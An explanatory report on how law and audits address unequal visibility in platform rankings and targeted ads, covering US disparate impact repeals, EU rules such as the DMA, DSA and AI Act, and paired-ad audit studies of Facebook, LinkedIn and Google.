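In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close workers' complaints that rested only on disparate impact. That December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers organisations receiving federal money. The Transportation Department did the same the following June (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The health department followed with a final rule, and KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) discusses its possible effects on racial disparities in care.

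These Title VI repeals are a drastic change for schools and hospitals. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that private parties cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI, so only the agencies could enforce the rules against it. The repeals change little for search engines and social networks, which Title VI seldom covers.

Two other agencies are closer to the subject. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, also cut back on disparate impact in August, according to *FTC pares back disparate impact* (Appel, 2026). *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau eliminated or narrowed three long-standing protections in Regulation B, which implements the federal ban on discrimination in lending. The version proposed in November 2025 would end lenders' liability for disparate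 impact and narrow the ban on discouraging applicants. Under the narrower ban, an ad that encourages one group to apply could not count as discouraging people the lender had not meant to reach.

That last change comes close to an official position on exposure, at least for credit. A bank that showed its mortgage ads only in white neighbourhoods could say that it had encouraged some people and said nothing to the others. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on 29 October 2026 to overturn the new rule. It was the second such lawsuit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

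An agency cannot repeal a statute, however. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and the Supreme Court has found it in the Fair Housing Act, so workers and renters can still sue on their own. Mobley is suing over age discrimination without the EEOC support he had in 2024. But private plaintiffs lose an investigator with the power to demand a platform's data, and few can afford to replace one. The EEOC's proposal to rescind the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule had reached the White House for review by October, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

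State law has moved in the opposite direction. California's employment rules on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, prohibit discriminatory effects as well as intent, and they list software that directs job ads to targeted groups as an example of a covered system. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in recruitment if it has a discriminatory effect. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules in December 2025 that also cover housing, lending and businesses open to the public. The executive order asked the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides such state laws.

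Protection varies even within one state. California's rules against discriminatory effects cover employment, but the Unruh Act, which covers businesses in general, requires intentional discrimination. Liapes could proceed under the Act because she alleged that Facebook's tools used age and gender directly. A woman in California who misses a job ad might therefore have a claim against the employer for the effect of its software, but if she misses an insurance ad, she would have to show that the platform took her sex into account.

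## The case for separate rules on visibility

A new shop with no reviews and a bagpiper with few listeners have no discrimination claim when a platform ranks them low, but they still depend on a company that can move them up or down without giving a reason. People who see unfair exposure as mainly a problem of platform power think the law should start from this dependence. They think it should regulate the ranking itself, whoever it disadvantages, without requiring them to find a comparator who was treated better.

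The EU has passed four regulations since 2019 that do some of this. A regulation, unlike a directive, binds companies directly, without national legislation.

| Regulation | Who must comply | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Platform-to-Business Regulation (2019), Article 5 | Marketplaces and similar intermediaries, and search engines, whatever their market share | Disclose the main ranking parameters and their relative importance |
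| Digital Markets Act (2022), Article 6(5) | Designated "gatekeepers" | Don't favour your own services; rank on transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions |
| Digital Services Act (2022), Article 27 | Online platforms, apart from small firms | Explain the recommender system and make its settings easy to reach |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 34, 35 and 38 | Platforms and search engines with over 45 million EU users | Assess and reduce risks to society; offer a version without profiling |
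| AI Act (2024), high-risk rules | Developers of AI for recruitment and the employers who use it | Manage risks, check data, document the system and keep people in charge of it |

### Telling sellers what counts

The Platform-to-Business Regulation requires a marketplace's terms to set out the main parameters that determine its ranking and why some matter more than others. Search engines must disclose their main parameters and the relative importance of each. A platform that lets sellers pay for a higher ranking must explain that too, but no platform or search engine has to publish its algorithm.

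In *Regulating Gatekeeper AI and Data*, Hacker, Cordes and Rochon (2023) read Article 5 as a requirement to work out which features matter most across all rankings. They show that this is much harder than estimating which features led a neural network to rank one particular lamp 40th, a task for which engineers already have techniques.

Even if the lamp shop gets a good explanation and learns that reviews count for a lot, it has no right to argue that they should count for less. Article 5 does not help the candidate in place 140, because the regulation protects businesses that sell to consumers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation, arguing that newer laws cover much of the same subject matter.

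### Favouring one's own services

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies only to gatekeepers, a few very large companies that the European Commission has designated because other businesses need their services to reach customers. Under Article 6(5), a gatekeeper may not rank its own products and services more favourably than similar ones from other companies. It must also apply transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions to the ranking.

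The ban on self-preferencing grew out of a competition case. The Commission fined Google 2.4 billion euros for placing its own shopping comparison service above those of its rivals, and an EU court upheld the decision in November 2021. Hacker and colleagues cite an estimate that Google's share value rose fivefold during the almost eleven years of proceedings. Competition law had required the Commission to define a market, prove that Google dominated it and show that the practice distorted competition. Under the DMA, the Commission doesn't have to do any of this, and the company can't defend itself by pointing to benefits for consumers. Fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide turnover.

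The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) applied the ban to Google Search. It found that Alphabet, Google's parent company, gives better treatment in the results to its own services for shopping, flights, trains, lodging, maps, translation, sports results and games. *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) reports a fine of 460 million euros, or 0.13 percent of Alphabet's turnover, for a breach lasting 28 months.

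That was much quicker than the older shopping case, even allowing for its appeal. The finding did not cover AI Overviews, the summaries that a language model writes for a search, which also affect what websites people see.

### Fair ranking beyond protected grounds

The Google decision is about a company favouring itself. Hacker and colleagues focus more on how a gatekeeper ranks other people against each other, and they think the duty of non-discrimination in Article 6(5) goes well beyond equality law.

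Hacker and colleagues start from the wording of Article 6(5) of the DMA. It lists "transparent", "fair" and "non-discriminatory" separately, so a gatekeeper can't comply merely by publishing its criteria. In patent law, owners of essential patents must similarly license them on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms. The EU legislature left out "reasonable", which in licensing mostly concerns the price, and Hacker and colleagues infer that it did not want to open a general review of prices. "Fair" has had little independent meaning in the patent cases, so the duty depends mainly on "non-discriminatory". Another paragraph of the DMA imposes a similar duty only for access to certain data. Article 6(5) has no such limit, so they conclude that it must govern the order of the list.

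They then distinguish discrimination under equality law from discrimination under competition law, and hold that the article forbids both. When a gatekeeper ranks people, such as those who offer services, a breach of equality law strongly suggests a breach of the DMA, though the gatekeeper might still have a justification specific to the DMA. They extend this to goods and companies, so a marketplace should not rank a firm lower because of its chief executive's sex or religion, even if customers would prefer that.

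That extension could matter to the lamp shop if a gatekeeper marketplace ranked it lower because of its owner's religion. EU equality law would probably not help, since it covers religion only at work, but Hacker and colleagues read the DMA as forbidding such a ranking.

Discrimination in the competition-law sense need not involve a human characteristic. Hacker and colleagues give the examples of a ranking that rewards sellers for signing an exclusive contract with the gatekeeper and one that rewards them for using its warehouses and couriers. Competition law usually requires a company to treat similar customers alike, but a ranking exists to put similar products in different places. Hacker and colleagues therefore ask whether each distinction has an objective justification. The criteria should be relevant to the comparison a consumer is trying to make.

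The lamp shop would have a complaint if it fell twenty places for using its own couriers even though its delivery was just as good, but not if it ranked low for lack of reviews, which shoppers reasonably care about. The bagpiper would also lose, because popularity is relevant to most listeners. The third man in the software ranking would lose despite his grievance under Biega and colleagues' measure, because the DMA, on this reading, governs the reasons for a ranking and not how steeply attention falls from one place to the next.

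The DMA's ranking rules may not cover all jobseekers, because the Act defines ranking as the prominence given to goods or services, or the relevance given to search results. A freelance translator offers a service, but a woman looking for a permanent job as a software developer may not.

The duty is also hard to check because a gatekeeper could discriminate in the competition sense by almost any feature, not just by a short list of traits such as sex and race. Hacker and colleagues propose that gatekeepers monitor their main parameters, investigate complaints and test their models regularly even without complaints. One test would produce each ranking twice, with and without the sellers' identities, and treat any difference as a warning sign. The Commission's finding against Google concerned Alphabet's own services, so it does not show whether the Commission or the courts would accept this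 wider reading of the duty.

### Self-preferencing as a fairness metric

*The Self-Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision* restates the ban on self-preferencing in terms of algorithmic fairness, with platform ownership as the protected attribute instead of sex or race. Haupt gives the example of an Amazon search for "usb c stick" in July 2025, where the first result was Amazon's own offer and the most expensive of the first three. A single search doesn't prove self-preferencing, since shoppers may have good reasons to prefer Amazon's offer.

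Economists have two families of tests for such cases. Tests that condition on observables compare products with the same visible features, such as price, delivery and ratings, and check whether the platform's own products still do better. Any remaining advantage counts as favouritism. These tests are simple and easy to follow. But the remaining gap is hard to interpret, because buyers may care about something missing from the data, and a feature like "shipped by Amazon" may be a proxy for ownership.

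Outcome-based tests estimate how often each product would sell at each position in the ranking. Under these tests, the platform favours itself if its products get more exposure than they would in the ranking that maximises sales, or whatever other outcome the test uses. This allows for the possibility that customers prefer the platform's own products. However, the tester has to know what would have happened under a different order, which usually takes an experiment or an accidental change in the ranking.

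Haupt follows the outcome-based approach and makes it more exact:

A ⊥ R | Y′

A records whether the platform owns the offer, R is the offer's place, and Y′ is the predicted chance of a click or purchase in each possible place. Under the formula, once the predictions and the competing offers are fixed, an offer's chance of getting each place must not depend on whether the platform owns it. The predictions must also be right on average about what would happen if the platform moved the offer.

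Suppose 12 percent of shoppers would buy Amazon's stick if it were listed first, and 10 percent would buy a rival's if that were listed first. Amazon may put its own stick on top. If 10 percent would buy either one and Amazon's stick still always comes first, Amazon is favouring itself.

Hacker and colleagues' test with the sellers' names removed would raise a warning in both cases if the 2-point difference came from trust in Amazon's name. For this reason, Haupt considers a ban on any use of ownership too crude.

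A platform could demonstrate compliance in three steps. First, it would screen the features used directly in the ranking and exclude any that correlate too closely with ownership, though it could still use these to predict sales. Second, it would show a random order to a tiny share of visitors, perhaps 0.01 percent, and use their choices to make and check its predictions. Third, it would test whether its declared ranking rule matches the rankings it produced. An advantage on any one part of the site, such as the home page, is enough to establish self-preferencing, even if there is none in the search results.

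The same definition would apply to AI shopping agents, which choose which merchants to consider and which pages to open before the customer sees anything. An agent's provider may earn a commission from some of those merchants. Haupt thinks such agents may steer customers much more than current platforms do.

The metric does not carry over to people. If A recorded a seller's sex, and buyers clicked less on women's listings, the formula would let the marketplace rank women lower as long as its predictions were accurate. Equality law gives businesses much less room to act on customers' prejudices, as Feryn shows. The formula would also let a product with a predicted rate of 10.1 percent come first in every search, ahead of one with 10.0 percent, the sort of outcome that led Singh and Joachims to propose fairness of exposure.

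### A feed without profiling

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates recommender systems, the software that selects and orders what users see. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters in their terms and conditions, and to give users direct and easy access to any setting that changes the order. Under Article 38, the largest platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, which means using personal data to make predictions about users. For most feeds, the obvious version shows posts in chronological order.

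In 2025 the Dutch digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom tried to enforce these duties against Meta. Facebook and Instagram had a chronological feed, but users had trouble finding it, and the apps went back to the profiled feed whenever someone closed and reopened them. Bits of Freedom and other organisations complained to the Irish regulator in April. After talks with Meta failed, Bits of Freedom asked the District Court of Amsterdam for an urgent order.

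Golunova (2025) reports in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right* that the court ruled against Meta on 2 October 2025. It held that Meta had broken Article 27 because the setting was not easy enough to reach in several places, including the Facebook home page. Switching people back also wore them down by making them choose again each time. The court held that this was a "dark pattern", a design that undermines users' free choice, which Article 25 forbids.

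Meta had two weeks to make the choice of feed permanent for users in the Netherlands, or face a penalty of 100,000 euros a day, up to 5 million euros. Bits of Freedom's policy adviser wrote in *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) that the organisation had won twice and had spent months using Meta's platforms to check whether Meta was following the court's orders.

The case is good evidence that ranking rules can be easier to enforce than equality law. Earlier that year, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had found that Meta discriminated in showing job ads, but its opinion was not binding. The choice of forum explains part of the difference, since the women's groups could also have gone to court. But the ranking duty was also simpler. A judge could check Meta's compliance by opening an app, and nobody had to prove who had missed which post, or why.

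The order gives the audience a choice and helps ranked parties only indirectly. A creator who gets little exposure in the profiled feed will do better only if enough followers switch to the chronological one, and most people keep the default settings. The order does nothing for the woman who missed the sawmill's job ad, because it covers feeds, not the ad auction.

### Job ads and applicants under the AI Act

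Product searches and social feeds mostly fall outside the strictest part of the AI Act, which is why Hacker and colleagues expected the DMA to affect large platforms more than the Act would. Recruitment is covered by that part, because the Act classes as high-risk any AI system meant for recruiting or selecting people, including systems that place targeted job ads, analyse and filter applications, or evaluate candidates.

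These rules will not apply until 2 December 2027, sixteen months after the AI Act's general start date, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. An amendment in 2026 postponed the rules, partly because European standards bodies had twice missed the deadline for the technical standards that companies are supposed to follow. The standards bodies published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026.

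Once the rules apply, developers will have to use suitable and representative training data and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. They will also have to document how the system works, including the relevance of its parameters and any potentially discriminatory impact. The Act also allows some use of sensitive data to correct bias, within limits. None of these rules sets a fair share of exposure for anyone. They may help the candidate in place 140 mainly by providing evidence, since regulators will be able to ask for tests that she could never run herself.

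A tool like LinkedIn Recruiter looks like a clear example of a high-risk system, because it exists to find and order candidates. Meta's ad delivery is a harder case. Classification under the Act depends on a system's intended purpose, and Meta can argue that its auction serves ads for shoes and holidays as well as jobs. But Meta asks advertisers to declare job ads and applies special limits to them, so it knows when it is distributing vacancies. If regulators accept Meta's argument, the Act will cover an employer's specialised advertising software but not Meta's ad delivery, where most of the steering may happen.

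### Whether fair competition is enough

Griffin, in *The Law and Political Economy of Online Visibility*, argues that the EU treats visibility as a market and only tries to make that market work better. Griffin borrows the term "market justice" for the belief that whatever an efficient market produces is fair. The Digital Services Act treats users as consumers who need information and choice, and creators as entrepreneurs who need protection from arbitrary treatment. If a platform demotes a video for breaking its policies, for instance, it must tell the creator why and allow an appeal. The creator can argue that the platform misapplied its own criteria, but cannot challenge the criteria themselves.

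Griffin thinks that the ranking criteria matter most and that platforms choose them for commercial reasons. TikTok had an internal tool that let employees pick videos to "go viral", and it promised extra views to creators who made content for certain marketing campaigns. When Instagram began to favour video over photographs, restaurant owners and tattoo artists had to start making videos to keep their audience. The rule was the same for everyone, but businesses without the time and equipment to make videos fell behind.

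The appeal procedure cannot fix a small average disadvantage. In Griffin's example, posts by LGBTQ+ creators are slightly less likely to become widely popular than posts by straight creators. No single post has a correct number of views, so no single appeal can succeed. A group measure of exposure would detect the gap, so the computer scientists' work is more useful here than the DSA's individual rights.

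But Griffin also gives a reason to distrust a simple count of exposure. Platforms and advertisers may promote gay creators who are cheerful and uncontroversial while suppressing those who are political or provocative. Gay creators' average exposure could then equal everyone else's, and the ranking would pass a parity test.

The objection applies well to the DMA. Hacker and colleagues bring protected grounds into Article 6(5), but otherwise they consider a criterion fair if it helps consumers choose. Such a criterion can still favour sellers who started with more money.

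The objection is weaker against the DSA as a whole. Article 34 requires the largest platforms to assess, at least once a year, the risks their services pose to fundamental rights, and it names the right to non-discrimination. That right comes from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which forbids discrimination on "any ground such as" sex, race, religion, disability or age. The list is therefore open, and the duty to assess risks extends beyond work and the sale of goods and services. A news feed that shows women fewer articles about investing might fall outside the 2004 directive, which excludes media content, but the platform would still have to consider the effect under Article 34. Article 35 requires platforms to reduce the risks they find and lists changes to recommender systems as one way to do so.

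Griffin accepts that these duties could in theory oblige a platform to give marginalised users more visibility, but doubts that they will in practice. The text is vague, and the companies themselves first decide what counts as a risk and what to do about it. Research on similar laws suggests that companies respond with paperwork and concentrate on risks to their own business. Independent auditors check the assessments, but Griffin expects them to concentrate on technical accuracy. The Commission makes the final judgement, so a creator who suspects that a feed disadvantages people like her depends on officials taking an interest.

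Officials have taken an interest in other risks. A 2022 code of practice on disinformation, which the DSA allows the Commission to use as a guide to these duties, commits platforms to design recommender systems that make false information less prominent. So the risk rules can shape a ranking when the Commission wants them to. The code also encourages tools that keep advertisements away from unsuitable content, and Griffin cites evidence that such tools have reduced the income and reach of political and LGBTQ+ posts.

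In July 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram break the DSA through features that encourage addictive use, particularly among children and vulnerable adults, according to Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*. The finding concerns the design of the product itself, which Griffin had doubted the rules would reach without strong pressure from regulators. But it protects the audience from seeing too much and does not address which creators the feed leaves out. A decision that made a platform change its ranking because the ranking disadvantaged a group of creators would answer Griffin's doubt much better.

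Griffin's preferred solution is public funding and other support for online media that do not depend on advertising, much as many European countries already fund broadcasters. A smaller step would be a code of conduct on discrimination in recommender systems, modelled on the one for disinformation. It could specify which groups platforms should compare and how to measure their exposure, and the Commission could pursue it without new legislation.

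## Do platforms cause the gaps in who is seen?

Under both equality law and the Digital Services Act, someone has to decide who is responsible for a gap in exposure. If a job ad reaches mostly men, the platform can blame its users, because more men may have been online or wanted the job. It can also blame the market, because other advertisers may have paid more to reach women that day. Critics reply that the platform's own predictions create or widen the gap.

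The first audits of online ads could not distinguish between these explanations. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney found that Google searches for names given mostly to Black babies were more likely to bring up ads suggesting an arrest record. Two years later, Amit Datta and others found that Google accounts set to female saw fewer ads for high-paying jobs. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) point out in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* that neither study could separate the platform's role from competition between advertisers and the activity of users.

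### How a paired-ad test works

In 2019 Ali and colleagues introduced the paired-ad test, in which an auditor runs matched ads at the same time so that differences in who sees them can be traced to the platform. Facebook had just told the US housing department, which was suing it, that there was "no evidence" its delivery system played a part in discrimination.

The auditor signs up as an ordinary advertiser and builds one audience, for instance 15,000 Black and 15,000 white adults. She makes two ads that differ only in what she wants to test, such as the job on offer. She gives both the same budget and objective and runs them over the same period. She then uses the platform's reports to work out who saw each ad.

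The racial makeup of one ad's audience is weak evidence that the platform caused a gap. If 60 percent of the ad's viewers are Black, perhaps few white people were online, or rival advertisers were outbidding the ad's buyer for them. But those conditions affect a second ad run alongside it equally. If only 50 percent of the second ad's viewers are Black, the difference comes from how the platform handled the two ads.

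The usual test of whether the difference could be chance is

Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

where s₁ and s₂ are the group's shares of the two audiences, s is its share of both combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of viewers. In one test, 52 percent of the people who saw an ad for DeVry University, a for-profit college, were Black, against 44 percent for Colorado State University. With 1,500 viewers each, Z would be about 4.4. An auditor who predicted the direction of the gap needs only 1.64 for 95 percent confidence, so at that size a gap of about three percentage points would be enough.

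Facebook reports viewers' gender but not their race. Ali and colleagues got around this with North Carolina's public voter records, which list race. They uploaded Black voters from one set of regions and white voters from another, so they could infer that a viewer in Raleigh was white and one in Charlotte was Black. To separate the effect of race from that of geography, they swapped the regions in a second audience. They discarded the roughly 10 percent of views that came from outside the chosen regions.

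### Facebook's reading of a picture

Ali and colleagues spent over $8,500 on hundreds of ads, starting with subjects that had no legal significance. Although the ads had the same target audience and budget, over 75 percent of the people who saw a bodybuilding ad were men, and over 90 percent of those who saw a cosmetics ad were women.

The photographs accounted for most of the skew in who saw the ads. When the researchers reduced the ads to a link and a blank image, men made up 48 percent of the bodybuilding ad's viewers and 40 percent of the cosmetics ad's. Adding the text and headline changed little, but adding the photographs brought back the full skew. In another run, the researchers swapped the photographs after six and a half hours. Within an hour, the gender makeup of the two audiences had almost reversed, though men and women were clicking at about the same rates as before.

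It was still unclear whether Facebook was responding to viewers' reactions or to the image itself. So the researchers made the photographs 98 percent transparent, which kept the image data in the file but showed users a blank white square. When they ran these ads to all US users, the audience was 58 percent male for the stereotypically masculine pictures and 44 percent male for the feminine ones. Users could not have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have classified the images and chosen an audience for them.

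Ali and colleagues used the same method to find the lopsided audiences for the lumber, cashier and taxi ads. They advertised eleven kinds of job for 24 hours, using five different pictures for each. Over 65 percent of the people who saw the janitor ads were women, and over 75 percent were Black. For the housing ads, the estimated white share of the audience ranged from 27 percent for luxury rentals to 49 percent for cheap houses for sale.

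Ali and colleagues warn that these figures describe their own ads, not all lumber or housing ads. A platform could also respond that lumber and supermarket jobs differ, so perhaps more men in the audience were qualified for lumber work and more women for supermarket work.

### Jobs with the same requirements

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann designed their 2021 audit to rule out differences in qualifications as an explanation. They paired ads for jobs with similar requirements at companies that employed different proportions of men and women. One pair advertised pizza delivery and grocery delivery. Anyone qualified for one of these jobs is about as qualified for the other, so qualifications could not explain why the two ads reached different people.

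| Job | Employer or industry with more men | Employer or industry with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers are men) | Instacart (more than half of drivers are women) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff are women) | Netflix (35% of technical staff are women) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (17.9% women in car dealerships) | Reeds Jewelers (62% women in jewellery shops) |

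Each pair of ads ran three times each on Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021, with neutral text and pictures and a different audience each time. On Facebook, all nine tests showed a statistically significant gender gap in the same direction as in the existing workforce, with the Domino's ad going to relatively more men and the Netflix ad to relatively more women. On LinkedIn, eight of the nine tests showed no significant gap. The ninth, a sales test, showed a barely significant gap in the opposite direction from what the researchers had predicted.

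LinkedIn ran the same ads for the same jobs, to audiences drawn from the same voter lists, but did not reproduce the pattern. This is evidence against the idea that such gaps simply result from how people look for work. The comparison is imperfect because the platforms' users may differ. LinkedIn also hides the location of viewers in counties with very few of them, so the researchers could not determine the viewer's sex for 31 to 43 percent of the views they checked.

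An advertiser's choice of objective can widen the gaps on Facebook, but it doesn't fully explain them. The researchers first used the objective that most employers would choose, which tells the platform to find people likely to act on the ad. When they repeated the Facebook tests with an objective that asks only for as many viewers as possible, the gaps shrank, but seven of the nine were still significant.

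The audit rules out qualifications as the reason for the gap, but not interest. Women in North Carolina may have been more likely to click on a grocery delivery job, so Facebook's predictions may have been right.

### Colleges and the problem of guessed race

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann applied the same idea to race in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024). Black students make up 25 percent of enrolment at American for-profit colleges and 14 percent at public ones. The researchers paired three for-profit colleges with three public universities that also offered part-time online degrees and weren't very selective. One pair was Strayer University, where 79 percent of students are Black, and Colorado State, where 7 percent are. Between April 2023 and April 2024, they ran ads for each pair on Meta's platforms for 24 hours, at 50 dollars an ad.

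With neutral pictures of a campus or a logo, the for-profit ad reached a higher share of Black users in all six tests, and the gap was significant in five. The researchers then used ads that the colleges had run themselves, choosing one with a Black face for each for-profit college and one with a white face for each public one. The gap for the Strayer pair rose from 7 percentage points to 11, and the difference was significant for all three pairs. A further round used DeVry and two other private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over marketing or recruitment as the for-profit schools. The ads for all three reached relatively more Black users than the public universities' ads, and the difference was significant for two.

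The colleges may be partly to blame. For-profit colleges have a history of aiming their marketing at Black students, and a model that learns from past interactions would learn that pattern. But if a college now selected a racially balanced audience, Meta would still not deliver its ads to one. The Equal Rights Center's lawsuit over college ads depends on evidence of this kind.

Most auditors don't have voter files that list race, so they often infer it, for instance from surnames and postcodes. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) shows that errors in those guesses make paired tests miss real skew. Suppose there are two groups and the guess is right 80 percent of the time for each. Every gap shrinks to 60 percent of its true size, because some of each group's views are counted towards the other. A real gap of 4 points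 would look like 2.4 and fall below the three-point threshold in the earlier example. The paper proposes a correction for the expected error. Without one, an audit that finds no gap is weaker evidence than an audit that finds one.

### The price of attention

The most serious rival explanation, from economists, is that some people cost more to advertise to. Lambrecht and Tucker (2018; final version in *Management Science*, 2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, ran an ad for careers in science and technology in 191 countries and meant it to reach men and women equally. Over 20 percent more men than women saw it. Women who saw the ad were more likely than men to click on it, so a lack of interest did not explain the gap. Lambrecht and Tucker concluded that younger women cost more to reach because so many advertisers compete to reach them.

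Suppose a thousand views cost the sawmill 8 dollars from men and 12 from women, because clothing and cosmetics companies are also bidding to reach women. Men and women are equally likely to click. A system trying to get the most clicks for 20 dollars will buy 2,500 views from men and none from women. If the sawmill spends 100 dollars and only 5,000 men's views are for sale, the system buys all of those for 40 dollars and spends the other 60 on 5,000 women's views. The larger budget makes the audience even without any change in attitudes about women and timber.

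The budget experiment by Ali and colleagues supports the price explanation. When the ad could go to anyone in the US, the correlation between the daily budget and the share of men in the audience was −0.88. But price cannot explain their other results. The bodybuilding and cosmetics ads had the same budget and ran at the same time, so reaching women cost the same for both.

One ad campaign shows how hard it is to separate the causes outside an experiment. The US state agency that Corpus and Koenecke worked with in 2024 ran two nearly identical sets of Google Search ads for its small-business help. For one set, the agency asked Google to maximise clicks, and 55 percent of views went to men, counting only users whom Google had labelled male or female. For the other, it asked Google to maximise conversions, meaning clicks on useful links after people reached the website. Men accounted for 48.6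 percent of those views, with no consistent lean in either direction from week to week.

Men clicked on the first set of ads at a higher rate, which would give Google a reason to favour them, but reaching women also cost more. When the researchers later spent equal sums on men and women separately, men still got 52 percent of the views in the click campaign. Corpus and Koenecke say they cannot isolate the cause because they can't see how Google's bidding works. An employer could not have split its spending this way, because platforms don't allow US advertisers to target job ads by gender.

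Whether a platform counts as causing a price effect depends on how one describes its job. Meta does not decide what a cosmetics company will pay, but Meta and Google run the auction and, in most campaigns, also place the advertiser's bids. Software that favors the cheapest clicks will turn a difference in price into a difference in who hears about a job. If a court treated that as indirect discrimination, the argument would be about whether saving the advertiser money justifies it.

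Paired-ad tests cannot detect a gap that affects both ads equally. If advertising to women costs more during the test, both ads reach fewer women, so their audiences match and the test shows no skew. LinkedIn's good result in 2021 means that it treated the Domino's and Instacart ads alike, but women on LinkedIn may still have seen fewer job ads than men.

### Campaigners' tests in Europe and beyond

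The tests that persuaded the Dutch and French equality bodies were simpler. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination* (2020) describes an early European example, in which Facebook showed an ad for truck drivers to 4,864 men and 386 women. Global Witness ran its tests first in Britain and then in five more countries. The French and Dutch ads ran over two-day periods.

| Country | Job | Who saw the ad |
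|---|---|---|
| Britain | Mechanic | 96% men |
| Britain | Nursery nurse | 95% women |
| Netherlands | Mechanic | 96% men |
| Netherlands | Receptionist | 97% women |
| Netherlands | Chef | 79% men |
| France | Psychologist | 12% men |
| India | Psychologist | 39% women |
| South Africa | Pilot | 45% women |
| Six countries together | Mechanic | 90.9% men |
| Six countries together | Preschool teacher | 78.6% women |

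The British figures come from Turner's *Facebook Accused of Sexism With Targeted Job Ads*. The Dutch figures come from Prakken d'Oliveira and the British think tank Ekklesia, and Ekklesia also reports the French and six-country figures. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports the Indian and South African results.

These tests did not control for qualifications as the 2021 audit did, and a two-day run is a small sample of a system that changes constantly. But price alone cannot explain the results. If women had simply been too expensive to reach in the Netherlands, the receptionist ad would also have gone mostly to men. Psychologist ads went mainly to women in Europe and South Africa but mainly to men in India, so the software seems to follow local patterns rather than apply the same job stereotypes everywhere. One would expect this from a model trained on users' behaviour, but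 that does not make it any fairer to Indian women who want to be psychologists.

Facebook replied to the British findings that its system tries to show people the ads "they will be most interested in", according to the reply Global Witness printed with its own statement. Facebook thereby accepted that it chooses who sees an ad, and gave relevance as the reason. Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that Meta did not answer when CNN asked in 2023 how it had trained the algorithm.

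### Audits of candidate rankings

Auditors have studied candidate search, where people are ranked, much less than job ads, although both belong to the same early stage of hiring. Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025) call this stage sourcing in *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, and note that each stage of hiring produces data that shapes the others in later rounds.

The best-known audit of a live CV search, from 2018, is by Le Chen and others. They collected results from Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder for 35 job titles in 20 American cities, covering about 855,000 candidates. They found a small penalty for women compared with men whose profiles had the same visible features. Their controlled experiments indicated that the sites did not use a candidate's inferred gender directly. Something else in the ranking, perhaps a feature that outsiders could not see, disadvantaged women,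 which would look more like indirect than direct discrimination.

A ranking audit can go further if the auditor sees an employer's own records. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) uses such records from Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. They contain about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each linking a candidate to a vacancy. An analyst at the agency turns an employer's vacancy into keywords and filters, then searches a commercial platform called TalentClue, which returns an ordered list of profiles. The analyst picks a shortlist from the list and sends it to the employer.

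Overall, the process looked fair. Women were 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The process looked less fair when Galdón-Clavell split the shortlisting rates by type of job.

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 to 24,000 euros | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Over 24,000 euros | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
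| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |

The ratio was 1.010 in jobs paying under 15,000 euros. The mid-salary and full-time ratios were below the US four-fifths threshold, which has no official standing in Spain. Women's profiles also went to vacancies that paid 1,147 euros a year less on average, and a gap remained within 15 of 20 sectors. In real estate and architecture, women were 27 percent of matched candidates but 14.6 percent of shortlisted candidates.

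The audit could not determine how much of this TalentClue caused. The vendor gave neither the agency nor the auditor access to its matching and ranking logic. Nobody recorded which candidates the searches filtered out, or which keywords and filters the analysts used, although TalentClue lets them filter by sex and age. The data did not include qualifications or experience, and 24 percent of entries had no gender recorded. Galdón-Clavell lists the candidate pool, the platform's filtering and the analysts' judgement as possible sources and concludes that their effects cannot be separated with this data.

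Other findings are less certain. Non-binary candidates were shortlisted at less than a third of the men's rate, but there were only 285 of them. The data included no candidates aged 55 or over, though they make up 15.6 percent of the city's workforce, and Galdón-Clavell acknowledges that someone may have removed them when cleaning the data. Even the reassuring hiring figure is uncertain, because the agency does not systematically collect employers' decisions after they receive a shortlist.

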